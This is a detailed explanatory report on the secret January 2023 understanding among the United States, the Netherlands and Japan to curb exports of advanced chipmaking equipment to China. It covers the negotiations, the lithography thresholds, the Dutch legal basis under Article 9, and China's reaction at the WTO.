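# The January 2023 US–Netherlands–Japan understanding on semiconductor equipment controls

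## What happened in January 2023, and why did Washington need two allies?

In January 2023 the United States, the Netherlands and Japan reached an unpublished arrangement to restrict exports of advanced chipmaking machines to China. Jake Sullivan, President Joe Biden's national security adviser, led the final talks, which ended in Washington on Friday 27 January. Bloomberg News' *Biden Wins Deal With Netherlands, Japan on China Chip Export Limit* (2023) reported that day, citing people familiar with the matter, that the two allies would apply to their own companies some of the export controls the United States had adopted alone in October 2022.

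None of the three governments announced it. John Kirby, spokesman for the White House's National Security Council, confirmed only that Dutch and Japanese officials were in Washington and that emerging technologies were on the agenda, according to Radio Free Asia's *Japanese and Dutch officials in US to discuss chips*. Some officials later told the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, that "understanding" was a better word than "deal" because details were still open. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, by Gregory Allen and Emily Benson, reports this and tries to work out the terms from public evidence.

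The United States had already barred exports of its best chipmaking machines to China. By one assessment its chip industry is the strongest in the world, but it needed the Netherlands and Japan because no single country makes everything a chip factory requires.

### The machines and who makes them

A chip begins as a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, on which a factory (a "fab") builds circuits layer by layer. Deposition machines lay down a film of material. Lithography machines shine light through a photomask, a transparent plate carrying the circuit pattern, to print the pattern on a light-sensitive coating called resist. Etching machines then cut away the film that the pattern leaves exposed, and process-control tools check the result. The cycle repeats many times. A fab that cannot buy one of these kinds of machine has little use for the others, so a country that controls the supply of one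 kind can hold up the whole process.

Three American firms (Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA), the Dutch firm ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron dominate the equipment market, according to a November 2022 Bloomberg report in the trade journal AJOT. Arab News Japan puts the combined share of US, Japanese and Dutch makers at around 70%. Their strengths lie in different equipment. US firms are the only suppliers, or by far the largest, of several types of deposition, etching and process control tools, and CSIS describes US equipment as an essential part of nearly every Chinese chip factory. In 2019, Dutch and Japanese companies, among them ASML and Nikon, held more than 99% of the world market for steppers and scanners, the lithography machines that project the pattern onto the wafer. Japan also dominates the tools that process resist and the electron-beam tools that make photomasks.

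Lithography machines differ mainly in the light they use, and shorter wavelengths print finer lines. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which is generated by lasers and focused by large mirrors. Only ASML makes them, and the one at the centre of the first US–Dutch dispute cost $150 million. Immersion deep ultraviolet (immersion DUV) machines rank second. They print through a layer of water and have been in commercial use since the mid-2000s. The less advanced types are, in descending order, "dry" machines, which use the same argon fluoride light source as immersion machines but no water (late 1990s), krypton fluoride machines (late 1980s) and I-line machines, which were already widespread by the mid-1980s.

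ASML and its rivals still sell improved versions of every DUV type, and Chinese fabs buy many of them to make older kinds of chips. China's leading lithography firm, Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), markets dry argon fluoride and krypton fluoride systems, but CSIS judged its most advanced machines to be prototypes and its DUV scanners to be more than fifteen years behind the Dutch and Japanese state of the art. SMEE had nothing on the market that could replace an immersion machine.

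### The October 2022 rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued its new rules for China on 7 October 2022. It justified them by China's use of advanced chips in weapons design, military decision-making and surveillance. The thresholds that separate advanced chips from ordinary ones appear in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, the press release of that day:

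- logic chips (processors) whose transistors rise from the silicon instead of lying flat on it, at 16 or 14 nanometres or below;
- DRAM, a computer's short-term memory, at 18 nanometres half-pitch or less;
- NAND flash, used for long-term storage, with 128 layers or more.

The bureau created a new entry on the US control list, 3B090, for machines that only advanced production needs. It covers 11 types of equipment by CSIS's count, and any sale of these to China required a licence. Chinese-owned buyers faced a presumption of denial, which means the bureau refuses applications unless there is a special reason to grant them. In practice, this is a ban. The bureau reviewed applications case by case for fabs in China owned by companies from trusted countries, and Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers soon received one-year authorisations to keep buying.

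Most chipmaking equipment is less specialised, and the same etching machine can serve an old production line or a new one, so the bureau controlled it by destination. An exporter needed a licence for any item under US jurisdiction, however ordinary, if the exporter knew it was going to a fab in China that made chips past the thresholds. As a result, the 14-nanometre facilities of SMIC, China's most advanced maker of logic chips, lost access to all American equipment, while its 28-nanometre facilities could still buy everything except the listed advanced machines. The bureau put similar limits on parts for Chinese firms trying to build such machines themselves.

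From 12 October it also required any "US person", which includes American citizens and residents, to get a licence to ship or service even foreign goods outside US jurisdiction if the work would help to make advanced chips in China.

### Where the rules stopped

Washington claims jurisdiction over some foreign-made goods under two rules. The foreign direct product rule covers goods produced with US technology or software, and the de minimis rule covers goods whose controlled US content exceeds a set share of their value, generally 25% for China. In October 2022 the Biden administration wrote new foreign direct product rules for advanced chips and supercomputers, so an advanced chip made in Taiwan with American tools could need a US licence before it was shipped to a Chinese buyer. *Netherlands and Japan Said to Join U.S. in Curbing Chip Technology* (Swanson, 2023) reports that these foreign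 direct product rules applied to chips but not to the machinery for making them.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022), in its summary of the new advanced computing rule, included some items used to produce, install or service chipmaking equipment in China among the foreign goods covered. A broad reading of that passage could include Dutch or Japanese products, but the Dutch government did not read it that way. Liesje Schreinemacher, the minister for foreign trade, told parliament in a letter of 1 December 2022 that the American measures affected Dutch companies indirectly, through their American subsidiaries and staff (Tweede Kamer, *Brief van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingssamenwerking*, 2022). In practice, an American engineer at ASML might need a US licence to service a machine in an advanced Chinese fab, while a Dutch colleague would not.

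The American parts in ASML's machines also gave Washington little control over their sale. The Commerce Department audited ASML's EUV machine during the Trump administration, and *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale* (Reuters, January 2020) cites a person familiar with the audit who said that the US content fell short of 25%. So ASML could keep selling China everything less advanced than EUV, a business worth more than €2 billion in 2021.

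### What Washington wanted from The Hague and Tokyo

Allen and Benson inferred two American aims from these market positions and the design of the October 2022 rules. Washington wanted to prevent backfilling, in which foreign firms sell what US firms no longer can. It also wanted to cut off China's access to Dutch and Japanese lithography equipment, which it could not do by controlling only its own companies.

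The worry about backfilling was that Dutch and Japanese firms would enter the equipment categories that Americans dominated. They had long stayed out because entering would have cost billions of dollars in research for a small and unprofitable share. Once the Americans had to leave the Chinese market, a newcomer could have it alone, and that might be enough to pay for the research. After growing on Chinese orders, the newcomer could compete with the Americans elsewhere. The United States would have given up revenue and created its own competitors, and China would still have the machines. CSIS estimated that China would need decades to replace the American equipment on its own, but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help.

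That last figure is questionable because Allen and Benson do not derive it, and it fits poorly with their own statements that the 11 listed machine types had no foreign substitute and that developing rivals might cost tens of billions. The underlying argument is sound even if the estimated speed is wrong. American officials themselves said, as AJOT reports, that the restrictions would lose effect over time if allies stayed out. Benson told Swanson that the Dutch and Japanese likewise worried that foreign competitors would take their place if they left China.

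The lithography aim requires less inference, because Americans had stated it publicly before the October 2022 rules existed. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a US advisory body, recommended that the three countries align their export licensing toward presumptive denial for EUV and immersion DUV machines. It reasoned that this would constrain Chinese production at 16 nanometres and below, the same threshold the Commerce Department later set for logic chips. The January 2023 talks were therefore only partly about closing a gap in the October rules, since on lithography they continued a campaign that had started in 2018.

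According to Allen and Benson, the United States acted first and negotiated afterwards because Chinese chipmakers were buying equipment as fast as they could in expectation of controls, and because Washington wanted to show its allies that it would bear costs itself before asking them to. They call the decision a gamble that succeeded. Clete Willems, a trade lawyer who testified to a House of Representatives committee on 7 February 2023, was more critical. In WorldECR's *US must work closer with allies over semiconductor exports rules*, he recalls that Dutch and Japanese companies responded to the rules by suggesting that their business in China would benefit, while US companies reported substantial harm. The Commerce Department had said that it briefed and consulted close allies beforehand, but those consultations had not produced matching controls.

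### From the EUV licence to the January talks

In 2018 the Dutch government licensed ASML to sell an EUV machine to a Chinese customer, SMIC according to press reports, but the sale never went through. People familiar with the US effort told Reuters that American officials looked for a way to block the sale outright and held at least four rounds of talks with the Dutch. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo pressed Prime Minister Mark Rutte in June 2019. The licence expired unused on 30 June, and when Rutte visited the White House on 18 July, officials handed over an intelligence report on the possible consequences of China acquiring the technology. The Dutch government issued no new licence, and ASML has not had permission to ship EUV machines to China since.

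Almost all of this comes from unnamed sources, but the expiry date comes from the Dutch licence database. The US ambassador to the Netherlands also confirmed in January 2020 that Washington wanted to discourage exports of chip technology to China (DutchNews.nl, *US ambassador confirms pressure to refuse ASML export licence for China*, 2020).

By mid-2022 the Biden administration had extended the request to less advanced machines, pushing for ASML to stop selling immersion DUV machines as well, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg. It also looked for a larger forum. *US-Dutch ‘deal’ on export controls reeks of coercion* (Van Gerven, 2023) relays an account by Politico in which Washington first tried the EU–US Trade and Technology Council, which failed because the European Union has no say over national security. Washington then tried the Wassenaar Arrangement, a forum of about 40 states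 that decides by consensus which goods with both civilian and military uses to control, but the Dutch would not sign anything there that singled out China, which left direct talks.

The talks sped up after 7 October. Alan Estevez, the under secretary of commerce in charge of export controls, said publicly that he expected a deal with allies in the near term. He and Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council planned a trip to the Netherlands for November, though people briefed on it expected no agreement. Schreinemacher answered in November that the Dutch would not simply follow, a position summed up in the headline of WorldECR's *Dutch will restrict China chip exports ‘on their own terms’* (2022). In December Sullivan confirmed the discussions with both countries, on the same day that China opened a case against the US controls at the World Trade Organization, according to Lincoln Daily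 News' *U.S. consults with Japan, Netherlands on chip restrictions*. The Commerce Department also blacklisted SMEE that month. CSIS thought this had probably helped win over the Dutch and Japanese, because their firms had less to fear from a Chinese rival short of foreign parts.

Both prime ministers visited Washington in January. A person familiar with US thinking told Alper (2023), in *U.S. talks with Japanese, Dutch to yield no immediate China chip export curbs*, that the visits would not produce immediate pledges. Biden met Prime Minister Fumio Kishida on 13 January, and Kurt Campbell, the White House coordinator for the Indo-Pacific, afterwards called their talks on export controls "very productive", according to Dawn's *Biden, Japanese PM Kishida held 'very productive' talks on China export controls* (2023). Rutte said the same day that the Netherlands did not feel pressured, according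 to Euronews (2023). He met Biden on 17 January and reported only "gradual progress", which CEPA, a think tank, interpreted as diplomatic language for disagreement.

The talks were over ten days later. Accounts differ on why the allies agreed. Van Gerven stresses the threat that Washington would extend the foreign direct product rule and block ASML's exports itself. Kilcrease (2025), in *Choking on Export Controls?*, credits persistent diplomacy, long technical consultations and goodwill built up through joint sanctions on Russia.

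Shortly before the final round, a source told Martina (2023), in *Dutch officials headed to Washington to talk controls on chipmaking gear*, that negotiators still feared even small changes to supply chains could bring back the global chip shortage. The source also said the Dutch insisted on controls tailored to national security that would not look like a favour to American toolmakers. The reports by Bloomberg, Swanson, Radio Free Asia and the Associated Press (Durbin and Madhani, 2023, *Biden's huge computer chips campaign against China has won over the Dutch and Japanese*) do not name the Dutch or Japanese officials who negotiated with Sullivan.

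## What was agreed, and why was it kept secret?

The three governments published no text, so the terms are known only from unnamed sources, a few guarded official remarks and inference. On 27 January, people familiar with the talks told Bloomberg that the Netherlands would stop ASML from selling China "at least some" immersion DUV machines, and that Japan would set similar limits on Nikon. A day later, the New York Times cited one person familiar with the terms, who said they included at least some restrictions on DUV equipment. Two people also confirmed the agreement to Reuters.

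The Associated Press had a different version. Its single source told Durbin and Madhani on 29 January that the allies would restrict China's access to "materials" used to make advanced chips. Taken literally, that would cover much more than equipment, because materials include high-end photoresist, a market Japanese suppliers dominate. Che's explainer for the South China Morning Post, *How US-Japan-Netherlands agreement on chip export restrictions may play out in China*, listed photoresist and equipment for older kinds of chips among the open questions. The Associated Press probably used the word loosely, since the rest of its article is about machines and the other reports do not mention materials.

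These accounts corroborate one another less than it might seem. None of the reporters said whether their sources worked for a government, or which one, so several reports may rest on the same few people. The accounts agree only that exports of some DUV machines to China would be restricted at some later date. They do not specify models, spare parts, servicing or how the allies would judge licence applications.

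### What officials said on the record

When a reporter asked Biden on 27 January whether the talks had covered a semiconductor agreement, he said yes, among many other things, "but a lot of it is private". Reuters' *Dutch PM Rutte* (2023) reports that Rutte, speaking in The Hague that day, doubted any result would be "very visible". Asked whether ASML would need to know about restrictions to apply them, he said the government's communications with the company were private too. In Tokyo, government spokesman Seiji Kihara promised "appropriate steps" based on the regulations of the United States and other countries, according to Reuters' *Japan, Netherlands to join U.S. in restricting chip equipment exports to China* (2023).

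Don Graves, the US deputy commerce secretary, came closest to confirming the deal on 31 January. "We can't talk about the deal right now," he told reporters, and suggested that they ask "our friends in Japan and the Netherlands". Alper and Shepardson (2023), in *U.S. official acknowledges Japan, Netherlands deal to curb chipmaking exports to China*, judged this the most direct acknowledgement by any US official up to then. His remarks are good evidence that a deal existed, but not of its terms.

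Japan's trade minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, seemed to contradict Graves two weeks later. On 14 February he said that Japan had made no decision to strengthen its restrictions on chipmaking equipment, according to a transcript from Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), *Press Conference by Minister Nishimura (Excerpt)* (2023). *Chips Chatter* (Carrillo and Kasulke, 2023) and The Japan Times (2023) report that he repeated this on 9 March, the day after the Dutch announced their plans, and said that Japan would consider "appropriate measures in light of developments in the Netherlands". Graves may have overstated what Japan had promised, but it seems more likely that Nishimura meant a formal decision on a rule. On 31 March his ministry published a list of equipment it intended to control, and three weeks is very little time to draw one up from nothing.

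ASML made the only on-the-record statement in January that touched on scope. On 28 January ASML (2023) said it understood that governments had taken "steps" towards an agreement on advanced chipmaking technology, "including but not limited to advanced lithography tools". The next day it told the Associated Press that it did not know any details. ASML was not a party to the talks, and its wording is vague, but "not limited to" was an early sign that the Dutch controls would cover more than lithography, the only technology the January press reports had linked with the Dutch side. Schreinemacher gave parliament the first official details on 8 March, in a letter published by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house. She named deposition equipment as well as "the most advanced" immersion DUV machines. She also wrote that the Netherlands had held talks with international partners, but she did not mention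 an agreement with them.

### How CSIS inferred the line at immersion DUV

Allen and Benson published their analysis for CSIS in March 2023, before Schreinemacher's letter. People with knowledge of the deal had confirmed to them that the allies would restrict exports of advanced lithography equipment to China and prevent backfilling. The sources did not say which lithography machines counted as advanced, so Allen and Benson tried to deduce it.

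They began by assuming that Washington had asked its allies for rules with the same purpose as its own, which was to stop Chinese-owned fabs from making chips past the October 2022 thresholds while leaving older production alone. They then had to work out which lithography machines a fab needs to pass those thresholds. Two of the five types were easy to place. The Dutch had refused EUV licences since 2019, so the allies only had to extend the EUV restrictions to Japan and to equipment other than scanners. I-line machines were too old to matter for advanced chips. The line therefore had to fall somewhere among immersion, dry argon fluoride and krypton fluoride machines.

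Allen and Benson put it directly below immersion, for several reasons:

- The 2021 recommendation by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, aimed at the same 16-nanometre threshold, had singled out EUV and immersion machines.
- The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, another Washington think tank, had called the same two types China's "top chokepoint" that year.
- On their reading of Dutch law, the government could already control EUV under the existing international list, so a new agreement only made sense if it went further.
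- Washington hoped to bring in the rest of Europe later, and a narrow line would make that easier. Most Chinese fabs make older chips, and controls on immersion machines would mainly limit what they could do in future.

Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, had argued that dry machines and even some krypton fluoride machines can print features finer than 45 nanometres if the fab exposes the same layer several times, a technique called multiple patterning. This would complicate any attempt to draw a line based on machine type. Allen and Benson accepted that multiple patterning on these machines might achieve this in theory, but replied that a fab relying only on such old equipment would find it extremely hard to make advanced chips in commercial quantities, at a competitive quality and price.

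A more serious weakness is that CSIS mostly infers what Washington got from what it wanted. Negotiations often end short of one side's opening request, and this one seems to have done so. Bloomberg's sources had spoken of "at least some" immersion machines, and Schreinemacher's letter covered only the most advanced ones. CSIS seems to have identified the right class of machine but overestimated how much of it the Dutch would control. The rules the two allies later published allow a closer check.

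Allen and Benson were less confident about the rest. They thought the agreement likely covered components for lithography machines, and they called a restriction on consulting and know-how "more speculative". They wrote that it might also have covered other equipment, materials and chemicals where the allies held a real chokepoint. They expected Japan and the Netherlands to copy the American distinction between Chinese-owned fabs and foreign-owned fabs in China. They cited no source with knowledge of the deal for any of these points, which are best read as informed guesses.

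The public record fits the word "understanding", which some officials had preferred to "deal". Benson told Swanson that it could take months or years for restrictions in the three countries to mirror each other. In March a Dutch member of parliament asked Schreinemacher what guarantee she had that Japan would adopt the measures the three countries had agreed. She replied on 11 April, in Boutkan and Schreinemacher's *Vragen van lid Boutkan* (2023), that Japan, like the Netherlands, decides its own policy. The same member asked whether she would withdraw the Dutch measures if Japan adopted only those that hardly affected its own companies, and she said no. Neither answer cited a binding promise among the three governments, though they may have exchanged some in private.

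### Why the governments said so little

Outsiders most often explained the secrecy as fear of Chinese retaliation. The Wall Street Journal reported this explanation at the time, according to DutchNews.nl's *Details of Dutch US chip technology deal sketchy* (2023) and *Japan and the Netherlands Limit Exports to China*, a summary by NAM, an American manufacturers' association. Allen and Benson also thought it likely, because China had often used trade restrictions to punish other countries. They described the secrecy as a concession to the allies, since the White House would have loved a signing ceremony. Graves's suggestion that reporters ask Tokyo and The Hague is consistent with their account.

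Both allies had a lot to lose if China retaliated. Schreinemacher told parliament in an April 2023 letter that trade between the Netherlands and China came to €73 billion in 2021. At Nishimura's February press conference, a journalist said China accounted for 33% of Japanese equipment makers' overseas sales in fiscal 2021, more than any other country. But the officials quoted here did not give fear of retaliation as their reason for secrecy, and Schreinemacher declined to speculate when members of parliament asked her in December 2022 how she expected China to react.

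Dutch ministers cited national security and the confidentiality of talks with other governments. Rutte called the subject so sensitive that the government would communicate about it only "in a very limited way". In November 2022, a member of parliament asked Schreinemacher whether Graves had requested a ban on older DUV machines when they spoke on 1 June. In an answer published by the Tweede Kamer, she said the conversation was confidential.

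Bloomberg's sources said that the two countries also still had to settle their legal arrangements, which could take months. This explains why there were no rules to publish in January, but not why officials would not say whether an agreement existed. CSIS pointed out that some of the changes might never become public, because the Dutch government can move from judging applications case by case to a presumption of denial without publishing anything. Even someone who had read all the published rules might therefore not know how strictly a government had agreed to apply them.

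When the allies began announcing measures, they avoided naming China. Schreinemacher's letter of 8 March does not mention the country. Derk Jan Eppink, an MP for the right-wing party JA21, asked her why, and she answered that Dutch export control policy is "country-neutral" (Eppink and Schreinemacher, *Vragen van het lid Eppink*, 2023). Nishimura likewise said he understood that the Dutch plans did not target a specific country.

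### What Dutch members of parliament learned in confidence

The Dutch parliament began asking about the Washington talks two months before they ended. On 23 November 2022, an aide to Alexander Hammelburg, a member for the liberal party D66, asked the trade committee's clerk to request a letter from the minister, Schreinemacher, about the talks with the United States and Japan, confidential if necessary (Dubbeldam 2022, *E-mailprocedure brief VS exportbeleid*). Schreinemacher replied on 1 December with an open letter and a confidential annex that members, but not the public, could read at parliament's information office. In the open letter, published by the Tweede Kamer, she described Dutch policy in general terms and declined to give other countries' positions. Officials briefed members privately on 8 December.

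On 12 December the business newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad reported in a headline that there was an agreement to limit exports of chip technology to China. Hammelburg and his party colleague Sjoerd Sjoerdsma asked the government whether this was true, what it had agreed and why it had not informed parliament. The ministers replied on 20 December that they could not discuss the talks, that no change of policy was at issue for the moment, and that they would inform parliament if one came (Hammelburg, Sjoerdsma and colleagues, *Vragen van de leden Hammelburg en Sjoerdsma*, 2022). The newspaper may have been premature, or the ministers may have used "change of policy" as narrowly as Nishimura later seems to have used "decision".

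Members could question the policy in public, but they could not use what they had read or heard in confidence. The Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een commissiedebat* (2023) records a committee debate on 21 December in which Koekkoek, a member for the pro-European party Volt, asked what purpose it would serve to put advanced DUV machines back on the international control list. As she understood it, the Americans had insisted on taking them off in 2014. She also argued that American motives were partly economic. Hammelburg asked how the government's criteria dealt with a threat from China five, ten or twenty years ahead.

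The timing of the briefings further limited their use. In April Schreinemacher listed two, on 8 December and 8 March. The first was too early to cover what the three governments settled in late January. The second took place on the day she announced the Dutch measures, too late for members to influence the announcement.

### Companies and investors

ASML had to plan for rules it had not seen, and as a listed company it had a duty to tell investors how the agreement would affect sales. DutchNews.nl reports a complaint from the shareholders' association VEB. Its spokesman, Joost Schmets, respected the subject's sensitivity but said "there is more at stake here than the interests of the government". ASML could say only that it expected no material effect on its 2023 forecast and could not estimate the longer-term impact. Several Japanese suppliers told Reuters they were not aware of any contact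 from their authorities about new restrictions, according to eeNews Europe.

The short-term damage looks small. ASML's shares fell about 2.5% on the Monday after the talks. Two days before the talks ended, its chief executive, Peter Wennink, said Chinese chipmakers were already adjusting their plans to the restrictions they expected. He forecast flat sales to China in 2023 and 25% growth for ASML overall. The complaint is stronger for longer-term decisions, such as how much capacity to build for Chinese customers, because the missing details could change those decisions.

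### China's response

The press reported the understanding on the day the talks ended, so the secrecy hid only its terms from Beijing. China's first public responses were diplomatic. Foreign ministry spokesman Wang Wenbin had already said in January that he hoped "the relevant countries will do the right thing". On 20 March, Het Financieele Dagblad published the Chinese ambassador's warning to the Dutch cabinet. Schreinemacher told parliament in April that the ambassador was responsible for his own statements and that the Netherlands was discussing its planned measures with other countries, including China.

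China complained about the secrecy at the World Trade Organization (WTO). At a meeting of the WTO's Council for Trade in Goods on 3 and 4 April 2023, a Chinese representative asked, "Does the agreement exist?", according to Ip in the South China Morning Post, citing Chinese state television. If it did exist, China wanted the three members to notify the WTO of it so that the others could review it. The fullest account, Kanth (2023), in *Trade*, draws on unnamed trade officials. They recalled China arguing that the three might be hiding the contents because the agreement broke trade rules, that there was reason to think the United States had applied pressure, and that the secrecy violated the WTO's principle of transparency.

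None of the three confirmed or denied the agreement. The United States replied that the council was not the place to discuss national security. Japan said it had long run strict export controls under its foreign trade law, in line with its trade obligations. The European Union answered for the Netherlands. In *China Insists US, Japan, Netherlands Clarify if They Have Reached Chip Export*, written for the Chinese outlet Yicai, Feng (2023) reported that the EU representative said the Dutch procedure was still under way and EU law allows member states to add national controls for security reasons. Agence Europe's *Beijing complains about Dutch export controls on semiconductors* (2023) and the trade newsletter WTTL give shorter, consistent accounts. The EU's answer avoided the question, which made some sense because the Netherlands did not yet have a measure in force.

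China was sharper with Japan, which had just announced its own plans. On 4 April the Chinese commerce ministry called on Tokyo to correct its "wrong practice", according to the WTO Center's *China urges WTO to sift US-led chip export curbs* (2023). Silicon UK's *China Asks WTO To Scrutinise Chip Export Restrictions* quotes a Chinese threat of "decisive measures".

It is hard to credit the secrecy with restraining China's response. Up to early April, China reacted with protests and procedural steps, which is what the allies would have hoped for. But China also had its own reason for restraint that spring, because its chipmakers still wanted to buy Dutch and Japanese machines while they could. The secrecy also gave China another grievance to raise in Geneva.

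On 3 July 2023 China announced that exporters would need licences from 1 August for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chipmaking. The Dutch government had published its export rule three days earlier, on 30 June (Government of the Netherlands, *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment*, 2023). The timing suggests retaliation but does not prove it. China cited its own national security, the licences applied to every destination, and China had an older and larger dispute with the United States over American controls. The Dutch and Japanese lists were also public by July, so even if the metals controls were a response to the allies, they cannot show whether staying silent in January had worked.

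## Why did the Netherlands want measures of its own?

Under a Dutch export list, the Dutch government decides whether each ASML machine can be exported. The United States could also have stopped the same machines by claiming jurisdiction over them itself. Either system would block a shipment that both governments opposed, but if they disagreed, or if one later changed its mind, the outcome could depend on which system was in place.

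### One scanner, two licensing systems

In January 2023, ASML did not need an American licence to ship an immersion scanner built in the Netherlands to a Chinese-owned fab for advanced logic chips. After the October 2022 rules came out, its chief executive, Wennink, had said they did not change the rules for "lithography equipment shipped by ASML out of the Netherlands", PBS reported.

If Washington had then extended its foreign direct product rule to chipmaking machines, ASML would have had to apply to the Bureau of Industry and Security for a licence, even though the scanner never entered the United States. The bureau's policy for a fab like this one was a presumption of denial. Washington could later have widened the rule to older machines, or relaxed it in a bargain with Beijing. American authorities would have investigated any breach. The Dutch government could have lobbied, but Washington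 would not have needed its consent for any of these decisions.

Under a national list, ASML needs permission from the Dutch minister for foreign trade. The *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023), a ministerial order published in the Staatscourant, the official gazette, sets out the procedure. ASML applies to the head of Dutch Customs and names the recipient, the end user and the final destination. Customs may ask for the sales contract and a statement of the machine's purpose. The minister can attach conditions to a licence, and can revoke it if ASML gave false information or broke the conditions, or for reasons of Dutch foreign and security policy.

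The minister can also rewrite the list, as a state secretary did in November 2025 (Staatscourant 2025). Schreinemacher told Eppink that the restriction had no end date but that the government can always withdraw an order it no longer needs (Eppink and Schreinemacher). The US government can ask the Netherlands to take any of these steps but has no power to take them itself.

A weakness of the national route is that the order covers only goods leaving the EU from the Netherlands, not what a company produces elsewhere. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, by Gregory Allen and Isaac Goldston, gives a Japanese example. In 2019 Japan began to require individual licences for sales of certain chipmaking chemicals to South Korea, and Japanese firms moved the production to their South Korean subsidiaries. A rule modelled on the American one could have covered that production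 too, because it attaches to the technology.

Export controls on scanners are harder to evade. Schreinemacher told Eppink that a scanner is too large and complex for a buyer to simply reinstall elsewhere. Staff from the Netherlands always have to help set it up, and that work also needs export licences.

Both systems can also apply to the same company at once. In late 2024 the Dutch government accepted that ASML must also follow American rules because it has sites in the United States. Van Gerven (2024) reports in *China condemns Dutch move to copy US export rules* that Washington and The Hague each licensed part of ASML's immersion range until The Hague took over all of it in September 2024.

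### Why the existing lists missed immersion machines

The Netherlands already required licences for everything on the EU's dual-use list, which takes its lithography entry from the Wassenaar Arrangement. According to a January 2022 correction in the Official Journal of the European Union (2022), the entry covered machines that used a light source with a wavelength shorter than 193 nanometres or could print a "minimum resolvable feature" of 45 nanometres or less. EUV light, at 13.5 nanometres, meets the wavelength criterion, but the light used in immersion machines does not because its wavelength is exactly 193 nanometres.

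The second test rests on a formula:

minimum resolvable feature = K × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the lens can handle, and a larger one prints finer lines. K reflects how far a chipmaker can push the printing process, and a smaller K means finer lines. The Official Journal text fixed K at 0.35. ASML's immersion machines have an aperture of 1.35, which gives 0.35 × 193 ÷ 1.35, or about 50 nanometres. This is above the 45-nanometre limit, so the control does not cover them.

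The entry could not have covered any machine that prints through water, however good its lens. With K at 0.35, a machine would need an aperture of about 1.50 to reach 45 nanometres, but the aperture cannot exceed the refractive index of the liquid under the lens, which for water is roughly 1.44 at this wavelength.

Real fabs print finer lines than the formula implies. The physical limit for K in a single exposure is 0.25, and multiple patterning, which the formula ignores, gives finer lines still, as CSIS pointed out. The Dutch order of June 2023 kept the formula and the 45-nanometre threshold but set K at 0.25, so the same machine now comes out at about 36 nanometres and needs a licence. Dry argon fluoride machines still fall outside the control, because without water the aperture cannot exceed 1 and the result cannot fall below about 48 nanometres. Changing K moved the cutoff from just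 below EUV to just below immersion, where Allen and Benson had expected it. A further condition, on how precisely a machine aligns successive layers, exempted the less advanced immersion models.

The obvious remedy was to correct the international list, but that required the consent of Russia, a Wassenaar member. In a committee debate on 21 December 2022, Schreinemacher called an update difficult "because of a number of members" (Tweede Kamer, *Wapenexportbeleid*, 2023). In her letter of 8 March, she wrote that Russia could block a proposal and that the chance of consensus was "small", but promised to submit proposals anyway (Dutch government, *Wapenexportbeleid*, 2023). CSIS went further and wrote that Russia had made clear it would veto any change. The deadlock therefore held up the EU list too.

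### The legal basis, and the one CSIS expected

The March letter set out a way around this under Article 9 of the EU's 2021 dual-use regulation, which lets a member state, for reasons of public security or human rights, require licences for goods that are not on the EU list. The Netherlands had written that power into its Strategic Goods Decree, which lets the minister create a national control list by ministerial order, without a vote in parliament or the consent of other EU members.

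Articles 9 and 10 of the regulation require the government to notify the European Commission and the other member states, and those states may then apply the same licence requirement. Schreinemacher wrote that no country had yet used this provision, and she doubted that many would, since few have such equipment.

After interviewing Sebastiaan Bennink, a Dutch export-control lawyer, Allen and Benson had instead expected the Dutch to use Article 4 of the same regulation, which covers goods that may be intended for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons or the missiles that carry them. They thought Washington had stressed China's nuclear and missile programmes so heavily partly to remind the Dutch that they could use this article. Duchâtel's *Europe in the New World of Export Controls* (2023) also named Article 4, but of the older regulation that the EU had replaced in 2021.

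The forecast was wrong, because the explanatory note to the Dutch order relies on Article 9. The note also cites an Article 4, but that is Article 4 of the Dutch decree. It lists weapons of mass destruction, alongside other military systems, as a possible use of advanced chips, but the legal ground is public security in general.

A national list made the control broader and easier to run. Under the weapons clause, officials have to connect the goods with a weapons programme. With the list, they can require a licence for every machine of a given type, whoever buys it, and look into its use afterwards. Allen and Benson were right on the more practical point, that the government could act under existing law. ASML had thought parliament would have to pass a new law.

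### The reasons the government gave

Schreinemacher explained the policy in her letter of 1 December 2022, the Dutch government's *Wapenexportbeleid* (2022). Officials judged exports of chip technology against three goals:

- preventing Dutch goods from contributing to undesirable uses, such as military deployment or weapons of mass destruction;
- preventing undesirable strategic dependence on other countries;
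- preserving Dutch technological leadership and Western standards.

By March, the third goal no longer mentioned "Western standards". The cabinet had adopted the framework on 18 December 2020, almost two years before the October 2022 rules. This timing supports the claim that the Dutch had reasons of their own, but it doesn't prove that they reached them unprompted, because the framework also came after the American campaign against the EUV sale.

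The third goal, technological leadership, is hard to reconcile with Article 9, which allows national controls for public security or human rights. The order's explanatory note therefore argues from security alone, and mentions the exceptional Dutch position in the chip industry only to support the claim that the measure is proportionate. Yet Schreinemacher had been open about the economic side. Laurens Dassen, a member of parliament for Volt, asked whether she took into account that economic motives might lie behind the proposed ban on DUV machines. In *Beantwoording vragen van het lid Dassen*, Schreinemacher (2022) answered yes and added that export control decisions involve several interests, including economic ones.

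Even under a "country-neutral" policy, officials consider the destination, along with the product, what it can do and who will use it, so the same scanner can get a licence for one country and be refused one for another. Schreinemacher defended case-by-case review by saying that the risk differs between transactions with the same country. Eppink suspected that this would create grey areas. Mustafa Amhaouch, a Christian Democrat, had argued in December that firms do not know where they stand if the government reassesses everything each time. Schreinemacher agreed that they needed as much clarity as possible but did not offer a more precise test.

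She used "surgical" to mean that the controls should cover only specific advanced equipment, without affecting the supply chains for ordinary chips. The explanatory note forecast only 24 licence applications at the start and about 20 a year after that.

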